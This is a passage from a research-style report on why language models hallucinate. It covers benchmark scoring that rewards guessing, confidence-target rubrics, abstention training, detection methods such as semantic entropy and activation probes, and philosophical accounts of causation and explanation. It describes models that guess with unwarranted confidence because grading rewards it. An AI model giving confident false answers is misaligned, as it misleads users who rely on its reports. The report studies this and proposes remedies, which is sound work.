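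The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer.

Researchers have also built tests specifically for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help. They contrast hallucination with a chatbot's habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which a single test can discourage because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. But a model that stops guessing loses points on most leading benchmarks. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind one of the newer hallucination tests, also argues that benchmarks that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence during post-training.

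### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering helps only when confidence is above the stated target. The table gives the penalty for four targets and the expected score at two levels of confidence.

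| Target $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that the mainstream benchmarks should adopt this practice.

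Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If the penalty is not stated, a model that often abstains will score better than one that rarely does when the penalty is high, and worse when it is low. If the penalty is stated, the same model can do best at every level by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below the confidence target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

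A model that behaves well under an open rubric may not do so in ordinary use, because people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. The three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" also don't cover hedged replies such as "probably Weber". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### A trial with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy for hallucinations on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions to find out whether grading discourages developers from reducing them. The model answers each question twice, then gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. The table shows the results when the question does not mention scoring. The shares of wrong and missing answers come from subtracting published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

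| Model | Correct / wrong / no answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and one third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it in every case.

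When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the check raised all four scores. GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, the experimenters changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers after a disagreement instead of abstaining, and scores rose slightly. The trial shows that open rubrics can favour such a technique, but it does not show that abstention has no downside.

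The models abstained more as the stated target rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

Stating a scoring rubric in the prompt can change a model's results considerably, as a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% unanswered and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. It gained about 6 percentage points of accuracy by answering a further 62% of the questions, which suggests that it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

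### Other causes in post-training

Training on human rankings of a model's answers may also encourage guessing, because raters may prefer a confident reply to "I don't know". The reductions in conspiracy theories and misconceptions show that such training can still improve accuracy overall. But raters can often recognise a popular myth, whereas they would have to check a birthday to know it was invented. The training could therefore remove popular myths while encouraging invented details. OpenAI's published rules for its models do rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but they don't assign numerical scores.

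Another possible cause is supervised fine-tuning on facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, which may teach it to state things for which it has no basis. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that simple fine-tuning on new information can first lower the hallucination rate and later raise it.

Reinforcement learning can also damage calibration, as it did in GPT-4. This causes false statements if it makes the model overconfident, but a badly calibrated model may instead abstain unusually often. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are evidence of overconfidence.

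These causes can operate together, but experiments could separate them. A developer could isolate the effect of grading by training two copies of one model on the same data and changing only the reward for abstention. To test the effect of new facts, the developer could keep the grading fixed and vary how many of the fine-tuning facts the model already knew. Researchers could also measure false answers and abstentions after each stage of post-training in models such as OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy from every stage. A rise in false answers after supervised fine-tuning would point to the worked examples, and a rise after preference optimization to the rankings. A rise only after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could come from either binary rewards or a loss of calibration, so researchers would still need the two-copy experiment to distinguish them.

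In the open-rubric results, one added instruction reduced the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered from 63.2% to 1.5%. Much of its abstention therefore reflects a policy about when to answer, which a developer can change without teaching the model new facts. The four larger models remained overconfident even with the stakes in the prompt, so changing the instructions alone would not be enough.

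### Training models to abstain

The simplest way to encourage abstention in training is to give it a fixed reward $r$ between 0 and 1, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below $r$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewards on several models. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

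*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a worse trade-off in search agents, which are models that look up information before they answer. When training started without prior examples of refusal, raising a fixed reward for refusing made the agents' answers more reliable but severely reduced the number of correct ones.

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusal required fewer resources but soon stopped helping. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, and the figure for wrong answers is calculated from the other two.

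| Share of refusals among the training examples | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0% | 0% | 47.0% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 10.7% | 38.8% |

The first step removed more than a fifth of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by half a point. Adding more refusals to the training examples barely changed how often the agent refused, and accuracy kept falling.

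*Abstain-R1* makes refusals more useful by adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning and rewarding the model both for abstaining and for giving a good clarification afterward. On its test of unanswerable questions, this training improved abstention and clarification more than using a larger model did.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that abstention training fixes the share of questions a model answers, although different uses need different amounts of caution. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged, estimate its confidence in each answer and withhold answers whose confidence falls below an adjustable threshold.

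The paper also shows why a single score can mislead. One hypothetical model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks more reliable, but the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Confidence targets make the choice between them explicit by setting a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the cautious model scores 4.9 over 100 questions and the bolder one scores 64. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, they score 4.5 and 0.

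### Error rates in late 2026

Error rates depend heavily on the questions. In 2025, OpenAI measured factual errors in everyday use, in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on. 4.5% of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, against 12.7% for the older o3. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. The newer model made 7.2 correct claims per response against o3's 7.7, so it did not reduce errors by saying much less. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the successor to gpt-5-thinking, performed about as well or slightly better on prompts that resemble such conversations.

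Models make more errors when tested on difficult questions without web access. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, answered 60.1% of the questions correctly on one of the company's internal tests and was unsure about 12.9%, according to the web summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It got the remaining 27% wrong.

The most current independent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of a test of recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstentions neither gain nor lose points. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. By subtraction, it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025)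 found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The gain is probably larger than these scores suggest, because the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, so they almost always abstain or give a partial answer when they do not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures above imply a rate of roughly 12 out of 21, or more than half, even though it leads on net score. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but a model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

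Newer models do not always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to outside sources. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

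## What an explanation of the error rate leaves open about one error

Suppose two base models, A and B, learn from different samples of the same body of text. In both samples the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, so the theorem of Kalai and colleagues predicts that each model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A tester asks both models for the birthdays of the same 1,000 people, and each model gets 200 wrong, but they never miss the same person's birthday. For example, A gets Ana Reyes's birthday wrong and Tom Birch's right, and B does the reverse.

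Suppose that every quantity in the theorem, such as the singleton rate and the measure of calibration, is the same for models A and B. None of these numbers would change if the models exchanged their lists of errors, so the theorem does not explain why A failed on Reyes and not on Birch.

A search of the training samples might reveal a reason if only B's sample mentions Reyes's birthday. But this is a fact about one person and one training set, and nobody could derive it from the singleton rate. A missing fact is unlikely to explain the Fidelio pair, because the same model names the right composer when asked a plain question.

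### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Epidemiologists face the same gap between a rate and a case. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, separated the causes of cases, which explain why some members of a population fall ill and others do not, from the causes of incidence, which explain how common the illness is. Rose compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied about as much among the nomads as among the civil servants, and he thought genes probably explained most of this variation. But the whole London distribution was higher. Someone could know why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads.

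A cause that affects everyone is hard to detect by comparing individuals. Rose imagined a population in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people there would conclude that the disease was genetic, because both groups smoked equally. Pretraining and grading are like smoking in that population, since they affect every answer a model gives. Comparing one model's true and false answers will mostly show what makes some prompts more susceptible, such as an obscure name. To detect the effect of grading, a researcher has to compare models with different training, which would not show why the form produced "Mozart".

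Low-risk individuals can also account for many of the cases. Rose cites figures on Down's syndrome in which mothers under 30 had half of the affected babies, because there were so many of these mothers, even though each one's risk was minimal. Mothers aged 40 and above had only 13%. A model could show the same pattern. If it gets 2% of 10,000 easy questions wrong and 50% of 100 hard ones, it makes 200 errors on the easy questions and 50 on the hard ones. Most of its errors would then be on questions it was very likely to answer correctly.

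### What selection explains about an individual

Philosophers of biology have argued over a similar problem. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level because the school admitted only children who did. The admission rule explains why the room contains only such children, but not why one of them, Sam, reads at that level, which depends on Sam's own development and lessons. Sober drew a parallel with evolution, which *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) summarises as the claim that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than that same individual having different ones.

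Karen Neander replied in 1988 that Sober had overlooked the cumulative effect of selection. When selection spreads a useful gene, it raises the chance that the next useful mutation will occur in an organism that already has that gene. Selection therefore helps explain how later organisms came to have combinations of traits that would otherwise almost never arise. The dispute continued into 2013, when Helgeson argued that a more recent critic, Bence Nanay, had failed to address Sober's position.

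Both views have a counterpart for language models. A developer who trains several models and releases the one with the highest test score is like the school. If the tests reward guessing, this choice helps to explain why released models tend to guess, but not why one of them answers a given form with "Mozart". Training is more like Sam's lessons, because each step adjusts the same model's parameters and builds on earlier steps. As Neander's reply would suggest, a model's training history helps to explain its individual answers. But the relevant history is the particular examples and adjustments that led the model to answer this form with "Mozart", and the statistical theory describes only what many such histories have in common.

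### General and actual causation

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about general causation, which philosophers also call type causation. "Thirty years of heavy smoking caused David's cancer" is a claim about actual causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) introduces the distinction with examples like these. A general claim can be true without holding in a particular case (VanderWeele, 2009). Rewarding guesses may cause language models to produce false statements in general, even if a particular false statement came from a myth repeated many times in the model's training text.

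Courts often identify an actual cause with a but-for test, which asks whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. If the user had typed the question instead of the form, the model would have answered "Beethoven", so the format passes the test as a cause of "Mozart". The test fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's rock would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown hers.

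Halpern's definition deals with backups by holding some facts fixed. An event $X=x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both $X=x$ and $\varphi$ happened.
2. There is another value $x'$, and a set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents $\varphi$. In symbols, $(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$, where $M$ is a set of equations for how the variables affect one another and $u$ is the background situation.
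3. No smaller part of $X=x$ meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. The same method works inside a language model. Suppose one component raised the logit of "Mozart", and a second would have raised it if the first had been inactive. Switching off only the first component leaves the answer unchanged, so a but-for test would not detect its role. If the experimenter also keeps the second component inactive, as it was in the original run, the answer changes.

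Finding an actual cause still requires general knowledge. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) work out what caused a particular forest fire from the facts of the day and general equations, such as one by which either lightning or a lit match can start a fire. A language model's parameters supply such equations exactly. However, the result depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the equations treat oxygen as background, it cannot count as a cause of the fire. Similarly, an account of "Mozart" in terms of the words in the prompt and one in terms of neurons may name different causes and both be correct.

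### Explaining one outcome rather than another

An explanation has to fit the comparison the questioner has in mind. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it came to India rather than to other countries. Philosophers call such explanations contrastive and call the alternative that did not happen the foil.

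Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation cites a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If both men had it, syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis but does not explain the contrast.

The explanation for why the model answered "Mozart" depends on the foil, the alternative with which that answer is contrasted. If the foil is "I don't know", the reward for guessing may be much of the explanation. If it is "Weber", a likely factor is how often each name appears in text about opera. In the single-case question, the foil is a false answer to the plain question, so the explanation needs to identify a difference between the two prompts or in how the model processes them.

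Lipton says the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself. A doctor would like to know how Smith would have been different without paresis. Since nobody can observe that, the doctor compares him with Jones and hopes the two men are otherwise alike. A researcher studying a language model can come much closer to the ideal, because the same parameters can process both wordings of a prompt. This makes a single case easier to investigate in a language model than in a patient, although a change of wording may alter many activations at once.

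### Why the general answer does not settle the single case

The argument has four premises:

1. The general explanation cites the aim of pretraining, the rarity of facts in the training text and the way tests score answers.
2. None of these differs between the two prompts of a near-identical pair.
3. The single-case question asks why the model answered one of those prompts falsely when it answered the other correctly.
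4. To answer such a question, an explanation has to cite something that differs between the two cases.

It follows that the general explanation alone does not answer the single-case question.

The second premise may seem too strong, because Kalai and colleagues identify kinds of prompt on which errors are more likely, including prompts unlike anything in the training text. If forms are rarer than questions in that text, the format is a relevant difference, but it would explain only why forms fail more often than questions. The model may answer hundreds of other forms about operas correctly, so an investigator would still have to show that the rarity of the format caused this failure. The rarity of the fact does not distinguish the two prompts, because the same fact answers both.

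An objection to the fourth premise comes from Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, who points out that a single factor can explain a contrast. If a coin has a heavy bias towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails. Sober proposes instead that $X$ explains why $E$ is true rather than $A$ only if $X$ describes what caused $E$ to be true and $A$ to be false, and

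$$\Pr\nolimits_X(E) > \Pr\nolimits_X(A).$$

Here $\Pr_X(E)$ is the probability that $X$ gives to $E$. The general explanation also fails this condition. Let $E$ be a false answer to the form and $A$ a false answer to the plain question. An explanation that supplies only an overall error rate of 20% gives both a probability of 0.2, so it does not make either more probable than the other.

Sober's condition also limits what the error rate can explain about a single prompt. He describes an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red. The contents explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, because the urn holds no purple balls. They also explain why each red ball drawn was red rather than green, but not why any green ball drawn was green rather than red. Likewise, an error rate of 20% explains, at best, why the true answers were true rather than false, and not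 why any false answer was false.

A physical account of every draw would explain all 1,000 results, but Sober notes that it might need a separate explanation for each and would lose the unity of the simpler one. Similarly, separate explanations of 200 false answers from a language model might not show that rare facts and grading contributed to most of them.

### Whether a high probability is explanation enough

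A critic could reject the third premise by dropping the comparison and asking only why the model answered this prompt falsely. Some philosophers would then accept a probability as the answer. Carl Hempel held that an explanation shows that the event "was to be expected". Salmon (1971) quotes and rejects this principle in *Statistical Explanation*. *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness* (Hempel 1968) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. In a deductive-nomological explanation, a description of the event follows logically from statements that include at least one law or theoretical principle. In an inductive-statistical explanation, statistical laws make the event highly probable. D. H. Mellor also thought that the probability must be high, and argued in 1976 that a smoker's cancer is not well explained if its probability is below one half.

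This view works for a birthday that never appeared in the training text. If the model has no other clue and gives a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The missing birthday explains almost entirely why the date was false, but it does not explain which false date the model chose, such as why DeepSeek-V3 once gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July rather than 15 June.

An error rate of 20% does not meet Hempel's standard, because a true answer was four times as likely as a false one. His rules also create another difficulty, which Railton (1978) illustrates in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* with a patient called Jones. Jones has glandular fever, and 99% of patients with that disease develop swollen glands, so his swelling seems to need no further explanation. But suppose Jones has had the disease before without swelling, and 90% of such patients have none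 the second time either. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity then rules out the 99% figure, because it leaves out a relevant fact about Jones.

For the Fidelio form, the same requirement leads from factual questions to questions about operas, then to opera questions in the style of a form, and possibly to this exact prompt. Under greedy decoding, this prompt produces "Mozart" with probability 1. Anyone with the parameters can derive that result, and the derivation would satisfy even the deductive standard. But the derivation, like a complete record of the activations, would not show which steps caused the error.

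Lipton makes a similar point about a car that belches thick black smoke. A complete derivation of the smoke would list many causes that the car also needs to run, so removing one of them might only stop the engine. To repair the car, the owner needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally.

### Whether a chance process is explanation enough

Richard Jeffrey argued, against Hempel, that when an outcome depends on chance, people understand it by understanding the process that produced it, and that this explanation is the same whatever the outcome. Railton developed the idea with the example of a random wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. The wheel will nearly always stop on red, but it would be strange if we could explain red and not black, since the same process produces both.

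Railton's main example is the decay of one uranium-238 nucleus during a very short interval. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the decay is extremely improbable. To explain it, Railton uses physical theory to derive a law that gives every undisturbed nucleus of this kind a definite probability of decaying in the interval. He then states that this nucleus was of that kind, concludes that it had that probability, and adds that it did decay. Railton thinks this explanation is complete, because no hidden fact determined the outcome.

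This account can explain a lucky guess. If a model has no information about a birthday and happens to name the right date, it got there by the same process that usually produces a wrong one. The account also suits some errors that depend on sampling. If the model answers the plain Fidelio question with "Mozart" on one run and "Beethoven" on most others, the probabilities and the random draw explain the "Mozart" answer. Railton would require physical chance, whereas computers usually produce pseudo-random numbers by a fixed rule. But the number drawn has nothing to do with composers, so knowing it would add little to our understanding of the error.

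Railton adds that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." Suppose again that 99% of patients with glandular fever develop swelling. The disease may by chance fail to cause swelling in the other 1%, or those patients may have a hidden condition that always prevents it. In the second case, the 99% figure only describes a mixture of two kinds of patient and explains nothing about any one patient.

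A model's error rate can hide differences between questions in the same way. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a tester asks all 100 again. If every question has an independent 20% chance of a false answer each time, the model will get about four questions wrong in both rounds. If it always fails on the same 20, it will get all 20 wrong again. In the second case, the error rate describes the set of questions, and each error comes from how the model processes that particular question.

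The second case includes facts that the model consistently states correctly in one wording and falsely in another. Neither reply explains such an error. The model can produce the fact, so the error was not probable, and greedy decoding involves no chance. With sampling, the random draw explains the result of a single run, but it does not explain why the change of format raised the probability of "Mozart" from 25% to 57% in the invented figures for Fidelio.

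### Which evidence answers which question

Research on how models work internally makes a similar distinction. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) distinguishes the circuit for a general skill from the circuit behind a single answer, where a circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out a computation. Researchers usually find the circuit for a skill by averaging each connection's effect over many prompts. Wu and Barez did this for GPT-2 Small on a task of naming the person who receives something, and kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. This circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance. When they applied the method to one prompt at a time, the resulting circuits recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute this partly to noise that averaging would have reduced, so a method that works for a general skill may be less reliable for one answer.

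The table lists four questions that someone might mean by asking why a model made an error.

| Question | What to compare | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the model make any factual errors? | Models with different training | Proofs about what training favours, and experiments that change the training objective or the reward for abstaining |
| Why does it make errors at about this rate? | Training sets with different shares of rare facts, and tests with different scoring | Counts of how often the training text states each fact, with measurements of calibration and abstention |
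| Why does this kind of prompt fail more often than others? | Large groups of prompts to the same model | Error rates by subject, rarity of the fact or format |
| Why did this prompt fail when a near-identical one succeeded? | Two prompts to the same model | Greedy decoding or repeated sampling to rule out chance, changes to one detail of the prompt at a time, and experiments that alter activations during a run |

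## Predicting which answers will be false

Someone can learn which prompts a model is likely to answer falsely, and be right most of the time, without knowing what makes any of them fail. The predictors may share a cause with the false answers without causing them, just as the drop in air pressure that moves a barometer's needle also brings the storm. Changing such a predictor would not prevent a false answer, any more than pushing the needle back up would prevent the storm.

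Researchers usually score such a predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### How often a fact occurs in the training text

Models answer more accurately about things that many training documents mention. Measuring this requires the training text, which developers often keep private. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used the RedPajama models, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They built an index that finds every occurrence of a sequence of tokens, then counted how often the pieces of each question appeared in the training text. For a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, one piece was "for the Communist".

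On general knowledge questions, these counts had an AUC of only about 0.6. The probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor. Combining the counts with that probability raised the best accuracy at telling true answers from false ones on TriviaQA from 77.6% to 78.1%, and on NQ-Open from 64.2% to 73.3%, though the NQ-Open results varied widely between runs.

Counting pieces of wording is a rough method, since a question made of common phrases may be about a rare fact. The frequency of wrong answers in the training text also matters. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a model can give a wrong answer because the training text links it to the prompt's terms more often than the correct one. Text about opera presumably mentions Mozart more often than Beethoven, which could lead a model to name Mozart as the composer of *Fidelio*. However, as *When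 the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points out, frequency helps explain which facts a model stores, but not why a model that has stored the relevant facts gives the wrong name when the prompt is more complicated.

### The type of request

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to judge how useful it is to warn people about a type of request. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within that type. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within that type divided by the number of right ones. They treat an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as high enough for a warning.

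They applied this to 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one tests, leaving out one skill with an accuracy of zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills reached the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2%. A warning would therefore not cover nearly nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors. Rose described this pattern, in which low-risk groups account for most cases.

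The type of request can be a much stronger predictor when some requests contain a trap. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 models 270 impossible programming requests, such as ones that named a software package that does not exist. The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. (The definition used here would exclude the 19% of hallucinations in which the model expressed doubt but wrote the code anyway.) The hallucination rate was 94% for nonexistent packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, 33% for nonexistent Java libraries, and 14% when the request misspelled the name of a real package.

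### The framing of the question

Dasu and colleagues also varied how a request began. Requests that started "For our internal docs, write a short example" led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for those that started "I'm learning" and named a programming language. The gap between the documentation opening and the two question-like openings was also 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points.

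Each request appeared in only one of ten frames, so different frames contained different tasks. The frames ranked in the same order after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request, which makes it less likely that the mix of tasks produced the gap. A stronger test would put every task in all ten frames. This would produce near-identical pairs, which could show whether a particular request has a different outcome in another frame. The existing figures cannot show this.

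### What a share of variance can show

Dasu and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in outcomes prompts and models each account for. They report 34% for prompt identity and 15% for model identity. The 15% follows from a table of the results with 270 rows for the prompts and 17 columns for the models, with a 1 for each hallucination and a 0 for anything else. The overall hallucination rate is 0.54, so the variance of the entries is 0.54 × 0.46, or 0.248. The models' individual rates run from 0.23 to 0.90 and have a variance of 0.036, which is 15% of 0.248.

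The remaining 51% includes any effect of chance and cases where one model fails on a prompt but another, equally good overall, does not. Separating the two requires more than one response from each model to each prompt.

The decomposition shows that knowing the prompt is more than twice as useful for predicting the outcome as knowing the model. On 33 of the 270 prompts, at least 16 of the 17 models failed, so switching models would rarely avoid those errors.

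These shares do not show what caused the hallucinations. "Prompt identity" covers everything about a prompt, including its frame, its programming language and the name of the invented package, and the 34% does not show which of these mattered. The shares also depend on what the researchers included. If they had tested only models with similar hallucination rates, the 15% would have been close to zero, even though the choice of models does not change how each one processes a prompt.

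The percentages also don't apply to a single error. They are shares of the variance across a whole table, and a single response has no variance to divide. It makes no sense to say that one invented package was 34% due to the prompt and 15% due to the model, because the response depended on both.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Other predictors examine the model's response to one particular prompt. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same prompt several times. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version:

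1. Sample $K$ answers to the prompt.
2. Use a second model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Beethoven" and "It was Beethoven" count as one answer.
3. Calculate the share $p_k$ of answers in each of the $M$ groups, and then the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\log p_k .$$

If six of ten answers to a question about Fidelio name Beethoven, three name Mozart and one names Weber, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten name the same composer, the entropy is zero, whether that composer is Beethoven or Mozart.

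The method therefore misses errors that a model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave the same output all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. Lower temperatures make the problem worse. *HACK* (2025) reports more high-certainty hallucinations when Mistral models sample at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1.

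Accuracy varies greatly with the test. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUC of 0.60, and a detector that combined it with 30 other signals reached 0.82.

### Probes trained on activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers train it on examples whose answers they have marked as true or false. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

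Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references as a model writes them. They used about 25,000 responses from five models, and Claude 4 Sonnet checked most of these with web searches. The table compares methods on Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the AUC, then the share of false items the method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. The LoRA probe adds small trainable parts to the language model itself.

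| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Trivia questions | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Medical answers (not used in training) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Mathematics (not used in training) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a long answer contains 1,000 names and dates, 100 of them false. At these rates, the LoRA probe would catch 72 of the false ones and flag 90 of the 900 correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop a model before it completed a doubtful answer. Stopping enough answers to reduce hallucinations by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

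A probe can make its prediction before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations at the last token of each question, separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong. They used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. Their probe for Llama 3.3 70B, trained on trivia, had an AUC of 0.83 on other trivia and 0.88 on which country a city belongs to, but only 0.50 on school mathematics word problems.

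Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and this was one of the wrong answers that the probe rated most likely to be correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects the model's confidence, which would explain why the probe misses confident errors.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that detectors performed much worse on unfamiliar data. They studied RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that may contradict a supplied document. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to one task, writing text from structured data, but in only about half of its responses to the other two. A rule that flagged every response to the data-writing task and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a leading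 detector that uses the model's internal activity.

The data-writing prompts were in JSON format, which a probe could detect perfectly from the activations, so detectors that seemed to detect hallucinations may have been detecting JSON instead. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested detectors developed on RAGTruth on another dataset, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Obeso and colleagues trained on more varied prompts and studied invented facts instead of contradictions, and either difference might explain why their probes transferred better.

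### Features as predictors

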